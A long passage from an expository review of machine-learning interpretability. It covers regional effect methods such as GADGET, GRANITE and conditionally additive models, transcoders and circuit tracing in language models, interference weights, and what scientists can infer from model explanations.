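The search is greedy, meaning it chooses the best split at each step without considering what later splits could achieve. It can therefore miss an interaction completely. Suppose the slope of x₁ is 1 when x₂ and x₃ have the same sign and −1 when they have opposite signs, and all four sign combinations are equally common. Splitting on the sign of x₂ or x₃ alone leaves both slopes equally common in each region, so the search can stop before finding that splitting on both variables would separate them.

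| Regions | Slopes of x₁ within each region | Variance left |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | Half 1, half −1 | 100% |
| Split on x₂ alone | Half 1, half −1 | 100% |
| Split on x₃ alone | Half 1, half −1 | 100% |
| Split on both | All 1 or all −1 | 0% |

No single split helps, so a search for regions for x₁ would stop without making any splits. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which allows any number of splits, but a stopping rule that requires progress ends the search before it can make enough of them. GADGET can avoid this problem if x₂ is also a variable of interest, because a split on x₂ shortens x₂'s own curves and so counts as progress. The simulations above don't test this case, because the first correct split already helps in each of them.

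Searching two splits ahead would find interactions that appear only after two splits, but it requires many more comparisons. With 10 candidate variables and 20 thresholds each, there are 200 possible first splits. A greedy search for a two-level tree compares 600 splits in total, while trying every first split with its best successors means comparing about 80,000. For ICE curves, the larger search needs no further predictions from the model, so it may be feasible for two levels. It would still miss an interaction that appears only after three splits.

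### Testing for interactions before splitting

With many variables, the search may also split on noise. Herbinger and colleagues therefore recommend first selecting variables with a permutation test, PINT. It shuffles the outcomes among the inputs, retrains the model and calculates each variable's heterogeneity. After 100 or 200 repetitions, it keeps the variables whose heterogeneity with the real outcomes exceeds about 95% of their values with shuffled outcomes.

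A simulation measured the test's error rates on data with four variables, of which only x₁ and x₂ could interact. When the interaction strength was zero, the test falsely flagged each variable about 5% of the time, as intended. As the interaction grew stronger, the test detected x₁ and x₂ almost every time and stopped flagging the other two variables.

The test also helped when x₃ was a noisy copy of x₂ but didn't interact with anything. It always rejected x₃, and it kept x₁ and x₂ in every run except a few with slopes. Without the test, GADGET also split on x₃, and sometimes on a variable that had no effect.

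Shuffling the outcomes destroys the main effects along with the interactions. If a model learns false interactions more easily from real data than from shuffled data, the false-alarm rate can exceed 5%. Herbinger and colleagues show that this can happen when inputs are strongly dependent. Friedman and Popescu's test, which shuffles only the errors of an additive model, should be less vulnerable because it keeps the main effects.

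The test can also reject a variable that would have made a useful rule, as it did with temperature in the bike-rental model. When the researchers added temperature anyway, because it plausibly matters to cyclists, GADGET used it to divide the working days and removed another 15% of the heterogeneity in the effect of the hour.

### Regions where explanation methods agree

Explanation methods often disagree, and *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) uses their disagreement to find regions. Its example is the function 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄, where x₂ and x₃ are each −1 or 1. A method that averages over x₂ gives x₁ an effect of zero, while a method that counts the whole interaction gives it 3x₁x₂. In the region where x₂ = 1, both methods give 3x₁.

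If two methods use the same background distribution and differ only in how they treat interactions, their disagreement is provably a weighted sum of interaction effects. Searching for regions where the average curve agrees with the ICE curves is therefore another way to search for regions without interactions, and REPID and GADGET are special cases of this approach.

GRANITE can also resolve disagreement between explanations that use different backgrounds. In the example, x₄ tends to be higher when x₃ = 1. An average over real inputs with a given x₄ therefore includes part of the effect of x₃, but a partial dependence curve doesn't. Splitting on x₃ removes this difference because x₃ is constant within each region, so the scientist no longer has to choose between the two averages.

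The researchers tested both uses on a neural network that predicts bicycle rentals. They learned the regions from one part of the data and measured the disagreement on another:

| Largest possible number of regions | Disagreement left, average curves and ICE curves | Disagreement left, two kinds of average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 26% | 37% |
| 4 | 10% | 15% |
| 8 | 3% | 11% |

Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that smooth effects may require many regions, so they leave interactions between pairs of variables in place and remove only those among three or more. One of their test functions is x₁ + 0.7x₁x₂ when x₃ is zero or positive, and −x₁ + 0.7x₁x₄ otherwise. A single split at x₃ = 0 is enough if the reader can see a surface for each pair. Without the surfaces, the rules would also have to divide the smooth products into many small regions. For a boosted-tree model of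 bike rentals, this approach needed only one split, between working and non-working days, with a surface for hour and temperature in each region.

### How much a few regions leave out

Effector, software by Gkolemis and colleagues, reports three scores with its plots. Importance measures how much a variable's average curve moves the prediction, and heterogeneity measures how far individual curves typically are from that average, both in the units of the output. Explained variance is the share of the variance in the model's predictions that all the curves together reproduce.

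For a bike-rental network, the hour has an importance of 122 rentals and a heterogeneity of 96. Effector divides the hour's curve into four regions, first by working day, then by temperature on non-working days and by year on working days. This reduces the heterogeneity to 55 rentals, about the same as the network's typical error of 54 on test data.

One average curve per variable reproduces 70.3% of the variance in the network's predictions. Adding the regions for the hour raises this by 18.7 percentage points, and adding regions for temperature raises it by another 1.1, to 90.2%. Effector rejects a split of the working-day variable's curve. That split would add 5.5 points on its own, but after the split for the hour it would subtract 4.5 points, because the explanation would count the same interaction twice. A split can therefore reduce heterogeneity without improving the explanation.

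The number of regions that a model needs varies widely:

| Model | Method | Regions | Heterogeneity removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, sign-changing formula | GADGET | 2 | 99% |
| Random forest, formula with four slopes | REPID | 4 | 97.5% |
| Neural network, bike rentals | GRANITE | At most 4 | 90% |
| Support vector machine, COMPAS scores | GADGET | 4 | 86% |
| Neural network, effect of the hour on bike rentals | Effector | 4 | At most 67% |
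| Random forest, spam filter | GADGET | 5 | 67% |
| Random forest, effect of age on survival of the Titanic | REPID | At most 8 | 64% |

(Effector's score is a standard deviation, so the table converts it to a variance to match the others.)

The two results for bike-rental networks differ partly because they cover different variables. GRANITE's figure covers all the variables, including the working-day variable. After a split on working days, that variable has only one value in each region, so its heterogeneity falls to zero. Effector's figure covers only the hour, whose curves still differ within each region.

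Dividing the input space into regions works best in the simulations, where a few thresholds determine how the effects vary. Models trained on real data are harder to summarise. In the Titanic model, the predicted chance of survival fell steeply with age for boys and young men in the lower classes, but stayed high at all ages for women with expensive tickets. Rules based on sex, class, fare and port of departure still left more than a third of the variation in the effect of age unexplained. Herbinger and colleagues say that GADGET works well only if the interactions aren't too local, and these results are consistent with that.

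### Building the regions into the model

A regional explanation of a trained network always leaves something out. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* avoids this with a conditionally additive local model (CALM), in which the regional curves are the model itself. To build a CALM, the researchers first train an accurate reference model, such as boosted trees or a neural network, and use it to find regions for each variable. They keep only the regions that noticeably help reproduce the reference model's predictions, then fit new curves to the data.

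Giving each variable its own regions greatly reduces the number of curves to read. Ten variables with two curves each have only 20 curves in total, but these can combine in up to 1,024 ways. A single tree shared by all the variables would need 1,024 regions to represent that many combinations.

The researchers compared CALMs with two other readable kinds of model, one with a single curve per variable and one that adds surfaces for pairs of variables. These are the R² values on three simulated problems:

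| Interaction | One curve per variable | CALM | Curves and pair surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sign of x₂ switches the curve of x₃ | 0.731 | 0.991 | 0.979 |
| The signs of x₁ and x₂ together switch the curve of x₃ | 0.476 | 0.990 | 0.711 |
| Smooth interaction of x₂ and x₃ | 0.531 | 0.958 | 0.972 |

Surfaces for pairs of inputs can't represent the three-way interaction in the second problem, but two rules in a row can. On the smooth interaction, the CALM divided x₃ into four ranges and nearly matched the surfaces.

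On 24 real datasets, CALMs were never clearly less accurate than models with one curve per variable. Models with surfaces did better than CALMs on eight of the 14 regression datasets and three of the 10 classification datasets. But they also gave readers more to examine, with 14 or 15 surfaces on average, while a CALM added about eight curves.

More regions improve accuracy, but with diminishing returns. On the regression datasets where boosted trees beat the one-curve model, CALMs closed a median of 17% of the gap with one level of rules, 37% with two and 49% with three. The median number of interactions a reader has to follow rose from 1.9 to 4.5 to 9.6.

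When a change in a feature crosses the boundary between two regions, the feature's own curve doesn't show the full effect. In the bike-rental CALM, the model switches to a different temperature curve between 6 and 7 in the morning. Moving the hour from 6 to 7 therefore also changes the contribution of temperature, which the curve for the hour doesn't show. Together with a similar switch in the curve for the year, this change adds between 36 and 334 rentals to the prediction, depending on the other inputs. Dotted lines mark such boundaries. A change in the hour that doesn't cross one has exactly the effect shown by the hour's curve.

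A scientist who wants to interpret the rules also needs them to be stable. Refitting each CALM on five overlapping subsets of the data produced the same tree all five times for 71% of the variables. This figure probably overstates the stability of the rules, because a variable that never splits counts as a match, and the method considers only about half of the variables for splitting. When the same rule recurred in at least three of the five refits, its threshold varied little, with a median spread of 0.08 standard deviations.

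## Can a network's weights give a description that holds for every input?

Average curves, interaction scores and regional rules all start from what a network does at particular inputs, so they depend on the choice of inputs. The weights are the same for every input, so a scientist who could interpret them would not need to average over inputs.

This works in a very small network. Suppose x₁ lies between −1 and 1, x₃ is either −1 or 1, and a network with two hidden units computes

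f = 3 ReLU(x₁ + x₃) + 3 ReLU(−x₁ − x₃) − 3

When x₃ is 1, only the first unit is active, and the slope with respect to x₁ is 3. When x₃ is −1, only the second is active, and the slope is −3. The average slope is zero, as in the earlier sign-changing formula, but we can read both slopes and the role of x₃ from the weights.

Larger networks are harder to interpret because they have more weights and because a single hidden unit, or neuron, often responds to several unrelated things, so its weights have no clear meaning. Researchers have therefore tried to describe networks in terms of components that each respond to one recognisable thing. Most of this work concerns language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text.

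### Transcoders

Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Every layer reads this list and adds its output to it. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers are small ordinary networks that process one token at a time.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train a substitute for each MLP layer, called a transcoder. It has far more hidden units than the layer it replaces, and a training penalty keeps most of them at zero for any one token. Researchers call these hidden units features. For a layer input x, feature i has the activation

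aᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

and the transcoder's output is the sum of aᵢdᵢ over all features, plus a constant. The encoder vector eᵢ determines what activates the feature, and the decoder vector dᵢ determines what the feature adds to the residual stream when it is active.

A feature j in a later layer computes eⱼ · x′, where x′ is the residual stream at that point. Since x′ is the sum of everything that earlier layers have added, it includes aᵢdᵢ. Feature i therefore contributes

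aᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The product dᵢ · eⱼ is the same for every input, so only the activation aᵢ changes. If the product is 0.5, feature i contributes 2 when its activation is 4 and nothing when it is inactive. This attribution has the form slope times input, with the product as a constant slope. Without the transcoders, the slope of a path through an MLP layer depends on which neurons are active.

The formula covers only direct contributions to feature j before its ReLU. If other contributions keep feature j below its threshold, adding 2 may not change its output. A feature's effect on the model's final output can therefore still vary with the input.

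Even so, researchers can use the fixed part to answer questions that a local explanation can't. For example, an experiment on one sentence might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, but not whether English surnames would also activate it. Dunefsky and colleagues can calculate how strongly every token in the vocabulary would directly activate a feature, without running the model on any text. For one feature in GPT-2 small, an early language model, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to European surnames, mainly Polish ones.

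They also tried to interpret 50 random transcoder features and 50 from an older method, sparse autoencoders, without knowing which were which. They found a pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the sparse autoencoder features.

### Why circuit tracing explains one prompt at a time

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic built on this method but used it mostly for local explanations. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) draw attribution graphs, which show how a model arrives at its next token for one prompt. Each node is an active feature, an input token or a possible output, and each edge is a contribution from one node to another. For example, an 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph for this prompt has separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features that promote the first letter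 of each word.

Attention is one reason for working prompt by prompt. How much a token receives from an earlier token depends on a product of their residual streams, so attention creates interactions, as the product wn did in the yield function. Ameisen and colleagues freeze these amounts at their values for the prompt, along with the factors that rescale the residual stream. The contributions between features are then linear and easy to calculate, but they apply only to that prompt. Golden's frozen Jacobians for language models have the same limit.

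Freezing attention can also remove the interesting part of the explanation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction comes from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because it also followed "Aunt". When the model answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph also doesn't show how it determined that 1945 was correct. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) consider it crucial to explain why attention goes where it does, and they present an improved tracing method for doing so. Their circuits are still specific to a prompt.

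An attribution graph reproduces the model's output exactly on its own prompt because Ameisen and colleagues add a correction for the transcoder's errors. As with equivalent linear mapping, the exact match does not show that the explanation is correct. Without the correction and the freezing, the 18-layer model with their largest transcoder had the same most likely next token as the original in only about half of test cases. A better test is to switch off one feature and see how much others change. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence between features in the graphs. Predictions of the effects of such interventions were reasonably good one layer later but became much worse over further layers.

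### Interference weights

The other reason is that the fixed connections link every feature to almost every later feature, including those that are never active at the same time as it. The number dᵢ · eⱼ for each connection is a virtual weight, which isn't stored in the network but can be computed from weights that are. When Ameisen and colleagues looked up the strongest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of them led to features with no obvious connection to games.

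Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, explain how such connections can arise. A network can represent more features than its residual stream has dimensions by letting them share dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The toy model squeezes a list of features x into a shorter list Wx, then tries to recover the original:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The table WᵀW contains the virtual weights. Ideally, each feature would have a weight of 1 to itself and 0 to every other feature, but this is impossible when there are more features than dimensions.

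Suppose three features share two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart and b = 0. Each has a weight of 1 to itself and −0.5 to each of the others. If one feature has the value 1 and the others are 0, the sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU sets the negative values to 0, so the output is correct. If two features have the value 1, each has an output of only 0.5. The unwanted weights therefore cause little error if the features rarely occur together.

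Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of an interference weight. The first is the difference between a virtual weight and the weight the model would have if it had enough room for every feature. Under the second, a virtual weight is interference if removing it does not increase the loss, which measures how bad the model's outputs are.

Olah and colleagues trained pairs of toy models from different random starting points, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The useful weights were clearly positive in both models, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. The useful weights were also larger, so a scientist could find them by ignoring small weights. But in a more realistic version, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated task, useful and interference weights overlapped in size. They describe these results as very preliminary.

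Interference weights are still part of the network, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs constructed to make a network fail. A scientist studying what a network has learned might reasonably ignore these weights, but they could matter when the network receives unusual inputs.

### Weighting connections by how often they are used

Testing every virtual weight by removing it would be far too slow in a large model. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder, for the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, has 30 million features and so hundreds of trillions of possible pairs. They use a cheaper approach, which multiplies each virtual weight Vᵢⱼ by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together. The simpler version is the expected residual attribution (ERA):

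ERAᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ × E[aᵢ, counted only where aⱼ > 0]

The other version, TWERA, gives more weight to tokens on which the later feature is strongly active:

TWERAᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

If two features are never active together, both scores are zero, no matter how large the virtual weight between them is. With TWERA, many more of the game feature's top connections made sense.

But both scores depend on the text used to calculate the averages. Suppose a virtual weight is 0.5, and the later feature's activation is always 0 or 1. If the earlier feature's activation in a collection of computer code averages 2 on the tokens where the later feature is active, TWERA is 1. If the earlier feature is never active on the tokens where the later feature is active in a collection of novels, TWERA is 0. ERA is similar to an average over many attribution graphs, so it needs a background distribution, like any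 other average of local explanations.

Ameisen and colleagues also found that some tiny virtual weights got very high TWERA scores, so the score does more than remove interference. It also misses inhibition. If feature i always prevents feature j from becoming active, the product aᵢaⱼ is always zero, so a connection that may be essential scores zero. Neither score includes contributions that pass through attention.

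A narrower set of inputs can make these weights easier to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least 10 of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 promote answers that end in 5. This is a regional explanation, because it covers only addition problems in one format. The team had an unusual advantage, since they could plot each feature's activation for every possible problem. When they had only examples of text, they mistakenly thought that a feature for 6 + 9 responded to any sum ending in 5.

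### A one-layer language model

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) tests how well removing interference works in a real, though very small, language model. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features, and calculated every virtual weight between its tokens, positions, features and outputs.

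This gave about 331 million virtual weights. The direct connections from 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions to 4,096 possible next tokens account for 21 million of them. In the network itself, all these connections pass through a residual stream of only 256 numbers, so training can't set them independently.

In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". But the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Raising the probability of "utions" lowers the probability of every other token, including the correct one, so this weight can only increase the loss.

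The researchers score virtual weights in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities. For a weight w that leads directly to an output token, it is

effectiveness = ½w² × E[s²p(1 − p)]

where s is the activation of the source and p is the probability of the output token. Suppose one weight is 3 but leads to a token with a probability of 0.00001, and another is 1 and leads to a token with a probability of 0.3. When the source is a token that is present (s = 1), the smaller weight is over 2,000 times as effective. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness moves "E" up to second place, behind "T", which is more likely to follow "IN".

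A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the loss from removing it, so harmful weights have negative values. Measuring helpfulness reliably takes up to a billion tokens, because a single weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others. A weight's effect can therefore change sign from one input to the next, even though the weight itself stays the same.

Sometimes the largest virtual weights are still useful, as with a feature for Chinese text whose largest weights are to the pieces that make up Chinese characters. But a feature for word endings in European languages, especially French, has its largest weights to Arabic script, and those weights are ineffective or harmful.

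Reading weights one at a time can also hide cancellation. One feature responds to line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, which makes it seem to track position. Positions also affect the feature through attention, and the direct and attention contributions add up to a nearly constant amount. Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead highlights the negative weights from other kinds of whitespace, which keep the feature from responding to that whitespace.

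The most effective weights were nearly always helpful. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective helpful weight of each type was at least 10 times as effective as any harmful one. Among less effective weights, helpful and harmful ones were mixed, so no cutoff on effectiveness can separate them.

The researchers then removed the least effective weights and measured the loss on new text:

| Share of virtual weights kept | Number kept | Rise in loss (nats) |
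|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.07 |

(A rise of 0.01 nats means that the model typically gives the correct next token about 1% less probability, and a rise of 0.07 means about 7% less.)

Most virtual weights can therefore be removed, but the 50 million that remain are still 17 times the number of parameters in the original network. Keeping only 1% of the virtual weights, about as many as the original network has parameters, made the predictions much worse.

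A better way of choosing weights probably wouldn't help much, because so many of them are helpful. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 48% had a positive average helpfulness, though some of these values were too close to zero to be certain. The most optimistic estimate, which adds up the benefits of individual weights, is that the best 2.4% would provide 90% of the total. That is still 8 million weights, and the effects of removing many weights at once may not add up this way.

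The shortened list also no longer holds for every input. The researchers calculated effectiveness on text from the training data and tested the pruned model on new text from the same collection. A weight that almost never matters in that collection could matter for another kind of text.

### Are these the right components?

The researchers attribute the length of the description more to the choice of components than to the network. The same function can take many terms to describe with one set of components and few with another. In one example, recoding ten binary digits reduced 1,024 interactions to one. The researchers suggest, for instance, that grouping tokens by language or part of speech might give a shorter description. They haven't found such a description, and their measures take too long to compute for the largest models.

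Others think that researchers gave up on neurons too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that the field misread the classic evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image classifier had seemed interpretable, but Cammarata reports that 99–100% of the last-layer neurons are easy to interpret in a version with an improved design and the same size and training data. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion piece on language models, reports that the neurons in MLP layers are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly.

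*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model promotes "John" for two seemingly unrelated subjects: the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

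If neurons are readable, a scientist may not need a transcoder. Doing without one would remove a source of error, but interference could remain. The weight from "IN" to "utions" connects two tokens directly, with no neuron or feature in between, so describing the MLP layer differently would not remove it.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made complete descriptions less of a priority. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now concentrates more on work that could improve AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey's reasons include an urgent need to detect and investigate misbehaviour in current models, so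 the change isn't evidence that a global description is impossible, though it may slow the search for one.

### A circuit for one heart cell

Biologists have begun to use transcoders too. Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues (2025), in *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models*, applied them to cell2sentence, a language model that reads a cell as a list of gene names, ordered mainly by activity, and names the cell type. They trained a transcoder for each MLP layer on data from human hearts, then traced the model's prediction for one endothelial cell, a type that lines blood vessels. VWF, PTPRB and SPARCL1, which all have known roles in endothelial cells, were among the gene names that contributed most to the prediction.

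This is encouraging, but the circuit may not describe the original model well. Replacing the MLP layers with transcoders raised the loss from 2.48 to 4.63, so the model typically gave the correct token about a ninth of its previous probability. (Without any MLP layers, the loss was 12.67.) The features were also less clear than those in ordinary language models. Only seven of 20 random features matched a specific gene or gene family. Many of the others responded to fragments of names, such as a 2 at the end, which carry little biological information.

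The circuit is also a local explanation, since it comes from one cell with one list of 128 genes. The virtual weights behind it are the same for every cell, but they don't show how often VWF affects the prediction. One could measure this directly by removing VWF from the lists of many endothelial cells and counting how often the predicted cell type changes.

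## What can a scientist conclude about the world from such a summary?

Removing the gene name VWF from the lists of many heart cells would show how a network uses that name, but not what the gene does in a heart. Freiesleben and colleagues call the study of the network a model audit and the study of the gene scientific inference, and they think confusing the two has caused much of the controversy over explanation methods.

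An auditor compares the model with something she already knows, such as a legal requirement or the right answer. She may care how it behaves on inputs that never occur in nature, because someone could still give it such an input. A scientist wants to learn something she doesn't know, so she can use only the properties of the model that correspond to something real. She still needs the audit first, to have a reason to trust the model. The discovery that an image classifier recognised horses by a source tag was an audit result, because it exposed a fault in the classifier but provided no new information about horses.

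### What a network can represent

In a traditional scientific model, each part stands for something. The linear model of school grades is

predicted maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

on a scale from 0 to 20, where 12.55 is the average Portuguese grade. The 10.46 is the predicted maths grade of a student who is average in Portuguese, and the 0.77 is the strength of the association, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. If the true relationship is close to a straight line, these numbers describe students as well as the model.

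Freiesleben and colleagues point out that nothing in ordinary training ties a network's individual weights to parts of the phenomenon being modeled, and that some training techniques deliberately spread information over many units. They call the analysis of single elements hopeless. More recent reports of interpretable neurons suggest that this is too pessimistic, but an interpretable neuron would still only show what the network computes, not whether the world works the same way.

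They argue that the network represents the world only as a whole. Training with squared error pushes it towards the best possible predictor, which is the average outcome among all cases with the same inputs:

m(x) = E[Y | X = x]

This average is a fact about the world. If a scientist could calculate the answer to her question from m, she can estimate it from a network that approximates m well. (A network trained on absolute error approximates the median instead, so the choice of error measure affects what an explanation is about.)

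### From a question to an estimate

Freiesleben and colleagues divide the work into five steps, which they apply to the network that predicts maths grades from all the student attributes:

1. State the question as a quantity. To ask how language skills relate to maths skills, they use the average maths grade at each Portuguese grade.
2. Check that the best predictor could answer it. It could, because averaging m over all students with a given Portuguese grade gives exactly this quantity.
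3. Define a calculation that works for any model f. Here it is E[f(X) | Portuguese grade], the conditional partial dependence curve. Small errors in the model must lead to only small errors in the answer.
4. Estimate it from the available data. Few students share some of the grades, so they add six copies of the data with the Portuguese grade shifted by one, two or three points in either direction. They regard such shifts as realistic, since performance varies from day to day and teachers mark inconsistently.
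5. Measure the uncertainty. Some of it comes from averaging over a limited number of students, and some from having trained this particular network on this particular sample.

The resulting curve depends strongly on the Portuguese grade only between about 8 and 17, where the confidence intervals are narrow. The intervals are wide outside that range because few students have such grades, so the curve may not really be flatter there. Most of the uncertainty comes from training the network, and a scientist who explains only one network never sees that part of it.

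Even these intervals may be too narrow. They rest on the assumption that the networks, if trained on many fresh samples, would on average equal the best predictor. Freiesleben and colleagues call this assumption strong and untestable. They also had to reuse the same students' data to imitate fresh samples, which can understate the variation.

This question may not need a network, since anyone could average the students' actual maths grades at each Portuguese grade. The network's lower test error doesn't by itself make its curve a better answer. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend networks for inference mainly when inputs are easy to collect and outcomes are hard to collect, and advise against them when a more reliable calculation exists. A network is more useful when the question involves many inputs at once, such as which students' maths grades are most closely tied to their Portuguese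 grades.

### Association and cause

The grade curve shows what maths grade to expect from a student with a known Portuguese grade, but not whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve anyone's maths. This is because a network trained on observations learns which variables go together, whether or not one causes the other.

Molnar and colleagues demonstrate this with simulated data in which two inputs cause the outcome and three others don't. A linear model fitted to all five has an R² of 0.94 and gives each input a coefficient of about 0.33 in magnitude. The model's explanation is clear and its predictions are accurate, but changing three of the five inputs it relies on would not affect the outcome.

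An ordinary partial dependence curve equals an average causal effect when the model predicts well and its other inputs are the right ones to hold fixed. Roughly, those inputs should include whatever influences both the input of interest and the outcome, and exclude whatever the input of interest changes. For example, if farmers tend to water their best soils, the agronomist needs to include soil quality. She should leave out the colour of the leaves in August, because water may raise the yield partly by keeping the leaves healthy.

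The ordinary curve can be a better choice than the conditional curve for a scientist with a causal question, even though Freiesleben and colleagues favour conditional methods for inference. Such a question usually requires removing the influence of correlated inputs, which the ordinary curve does if the data contain the combinations of inputs it averages over.

In the yield function w + n + 2wn, more water lowers the yield where nitrogen is below −0.5. A regional claim like this raises two causal questions: whether water does harm in that region, and whether low nitrogen is the reason. Suppose nitrogen-poor plots also tend to drain badly, and bad drainage is the real reason water harms them. The rule would still pick out the right plots, so a farmer could use it to decide where to irrigate, but adding nitrogen to those plots wouldn't make irrigation worthwhile. Answering the first question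 requires an experiment that varies the water in the region, and answering the second requires another that varies the nitrogen.

### Why local effects are harder to establish than averages

A slope estimated within one region is less precise because it uses fewer data. With a quarter of the observations, its standard error doubles, other things being equal. The difference between two regions' slopes is even less precise than either slope. If the agronomist splits her plots in half and compares the slopes, the standard error of the difference is twice that of the slope over all plots. She would need four times as many plots to estimate the difference as precisely as she now estimates the overall slope.

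The search for regions also favours differences that arose by chance. An algorithm chooses a boundary because the effects on either side of it differ in this dataset, so the difference will tend to be smaller in new data. Each extra region also adds opportunities for false findings. Molnar and colleagues calculate that testing 50 irrelevant inputs at the 5% level produces at least one "significant" result 92% of the time. Testing 10 inputs in each of eight regions would raise that to 98%, if the tests were independent.

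Slopes at single points can also fail the requirement in step 3. Adding 0.01 × sin(1000x) to a model changes no prediction by more than 0.01 but can change the slope at a point by as much as 10. No realistic test of accuracy would distinguish the two models. Their average slopes over an interval of length 1 differ by at most 0.02, so an average can be trustworthy even when the local slopes behind it are not. For the same reason, finite differences over a sensible step are much safer than slopes at single points.

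Correlated inputs allow equally accurate models to differ in a more interesting way. Suppose the agronomist also measures drainage, d, which has a correlation of 0.99 with nitrogen, while water is unrelated to both. Consider these two models:

first model: w + n + 2wn
second model: w + n + 2wd

In both models, the average effect of water is 1. The variance of the difference between their predictions is only about 1% of the variance of the predictions, so with noisy yields the scientist could easily find the models equally accurate. But a search for regions would divide the plots by nitrogen in the first model and by drainage in the second. If she added one unit of nitrogen without changing the drainage, the effect of water would rise by 2 in the first model and stay the same in the second.

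### Do equally accurate models agree in practice?

Statisticians call a collection of models with nearly the same accuracy a Rashomon set. Herbinger and colleagues warn that the regions found by their method, GADGET, are specific to one fitted model and may differ for another model in the set.

Even averages can differ between models with similar error. In *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025) used automated software to train up to about 20 models on each of 35 datasets. They kept the models whose error was within 5% of the best model's and calculated a confidence interval for the average of their partial dependence curves. In 15 of the 29 datasets with results, the intervals contained less than 70% of the best model's curve.

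That figure is hard to interpret, because the interval is for the mean curve and so tends to shrink as the number of models grows. With only two or three models, the interval is wide enough to cover all their curves, so it contains the best model's curve almost automatically. This accounts for all eight datasets with coverage above 95%. The shrinking interval may also help explain why Cavus and colleagues found lower coverage where a larger share of the models were good, which they attribute to a greater diversity of models. Their results show that the best model's curve is often not typical of its competitors, but they don't show how large the differences are in practice.

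Rankings of inputs can change more. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compares ten models per dataset. In one dataset, the same input ranks first in one model and 11th out of 20 in another, although the two models are nearly identical in accuracy. This is an extreme case, and rankings vary by about 10% on average. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) reports an even wider range for two inputs in a set of similarly accurate decision trees. Each ranges from no importance to the highest importance. Both inputs are yes/no questions about prior offences, so a tree that uses one may gain little from also using the other.

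Explanations differ especially often between models of different types. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) used 24 datasets to make 93,510 comparisons between classifiers that gave the same answers. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation between the models' Shapley values was below 0.5. In one example, a tree-based model and a linear model both rate a defendant as high-risk, but the tree-based model relies most on prior convictions and the linear model on age.

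"The same answers" here means the same class labels, so predicted risks of 55% and 95% can count as agreement. Shapley values depend only on the function and the background distribution, so two models that computed the same function would have the same values. The disagreement therefore shows that the functions differ even though the labels match. They differ partly because linear models can't represent interactions, which Thackshanaramana identifies as a source of the gap between model types.

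Retraining the same kind of model usually changes less, but not always. In one gene-expression pipeline that *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* examined, changing only the random seed left most explanations pointing in the same direction. A few had the opposite sign, and nothing in the pipeline showed in advance which ones. In a reconstructed biomarker workflow, explanations from different refits had an average cosine similarity of 0.018, so they were practically unrelated. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found that retraining the model generally caused more of the disagreement on small datasets, while rerunning the explanation method caused more on large ones.

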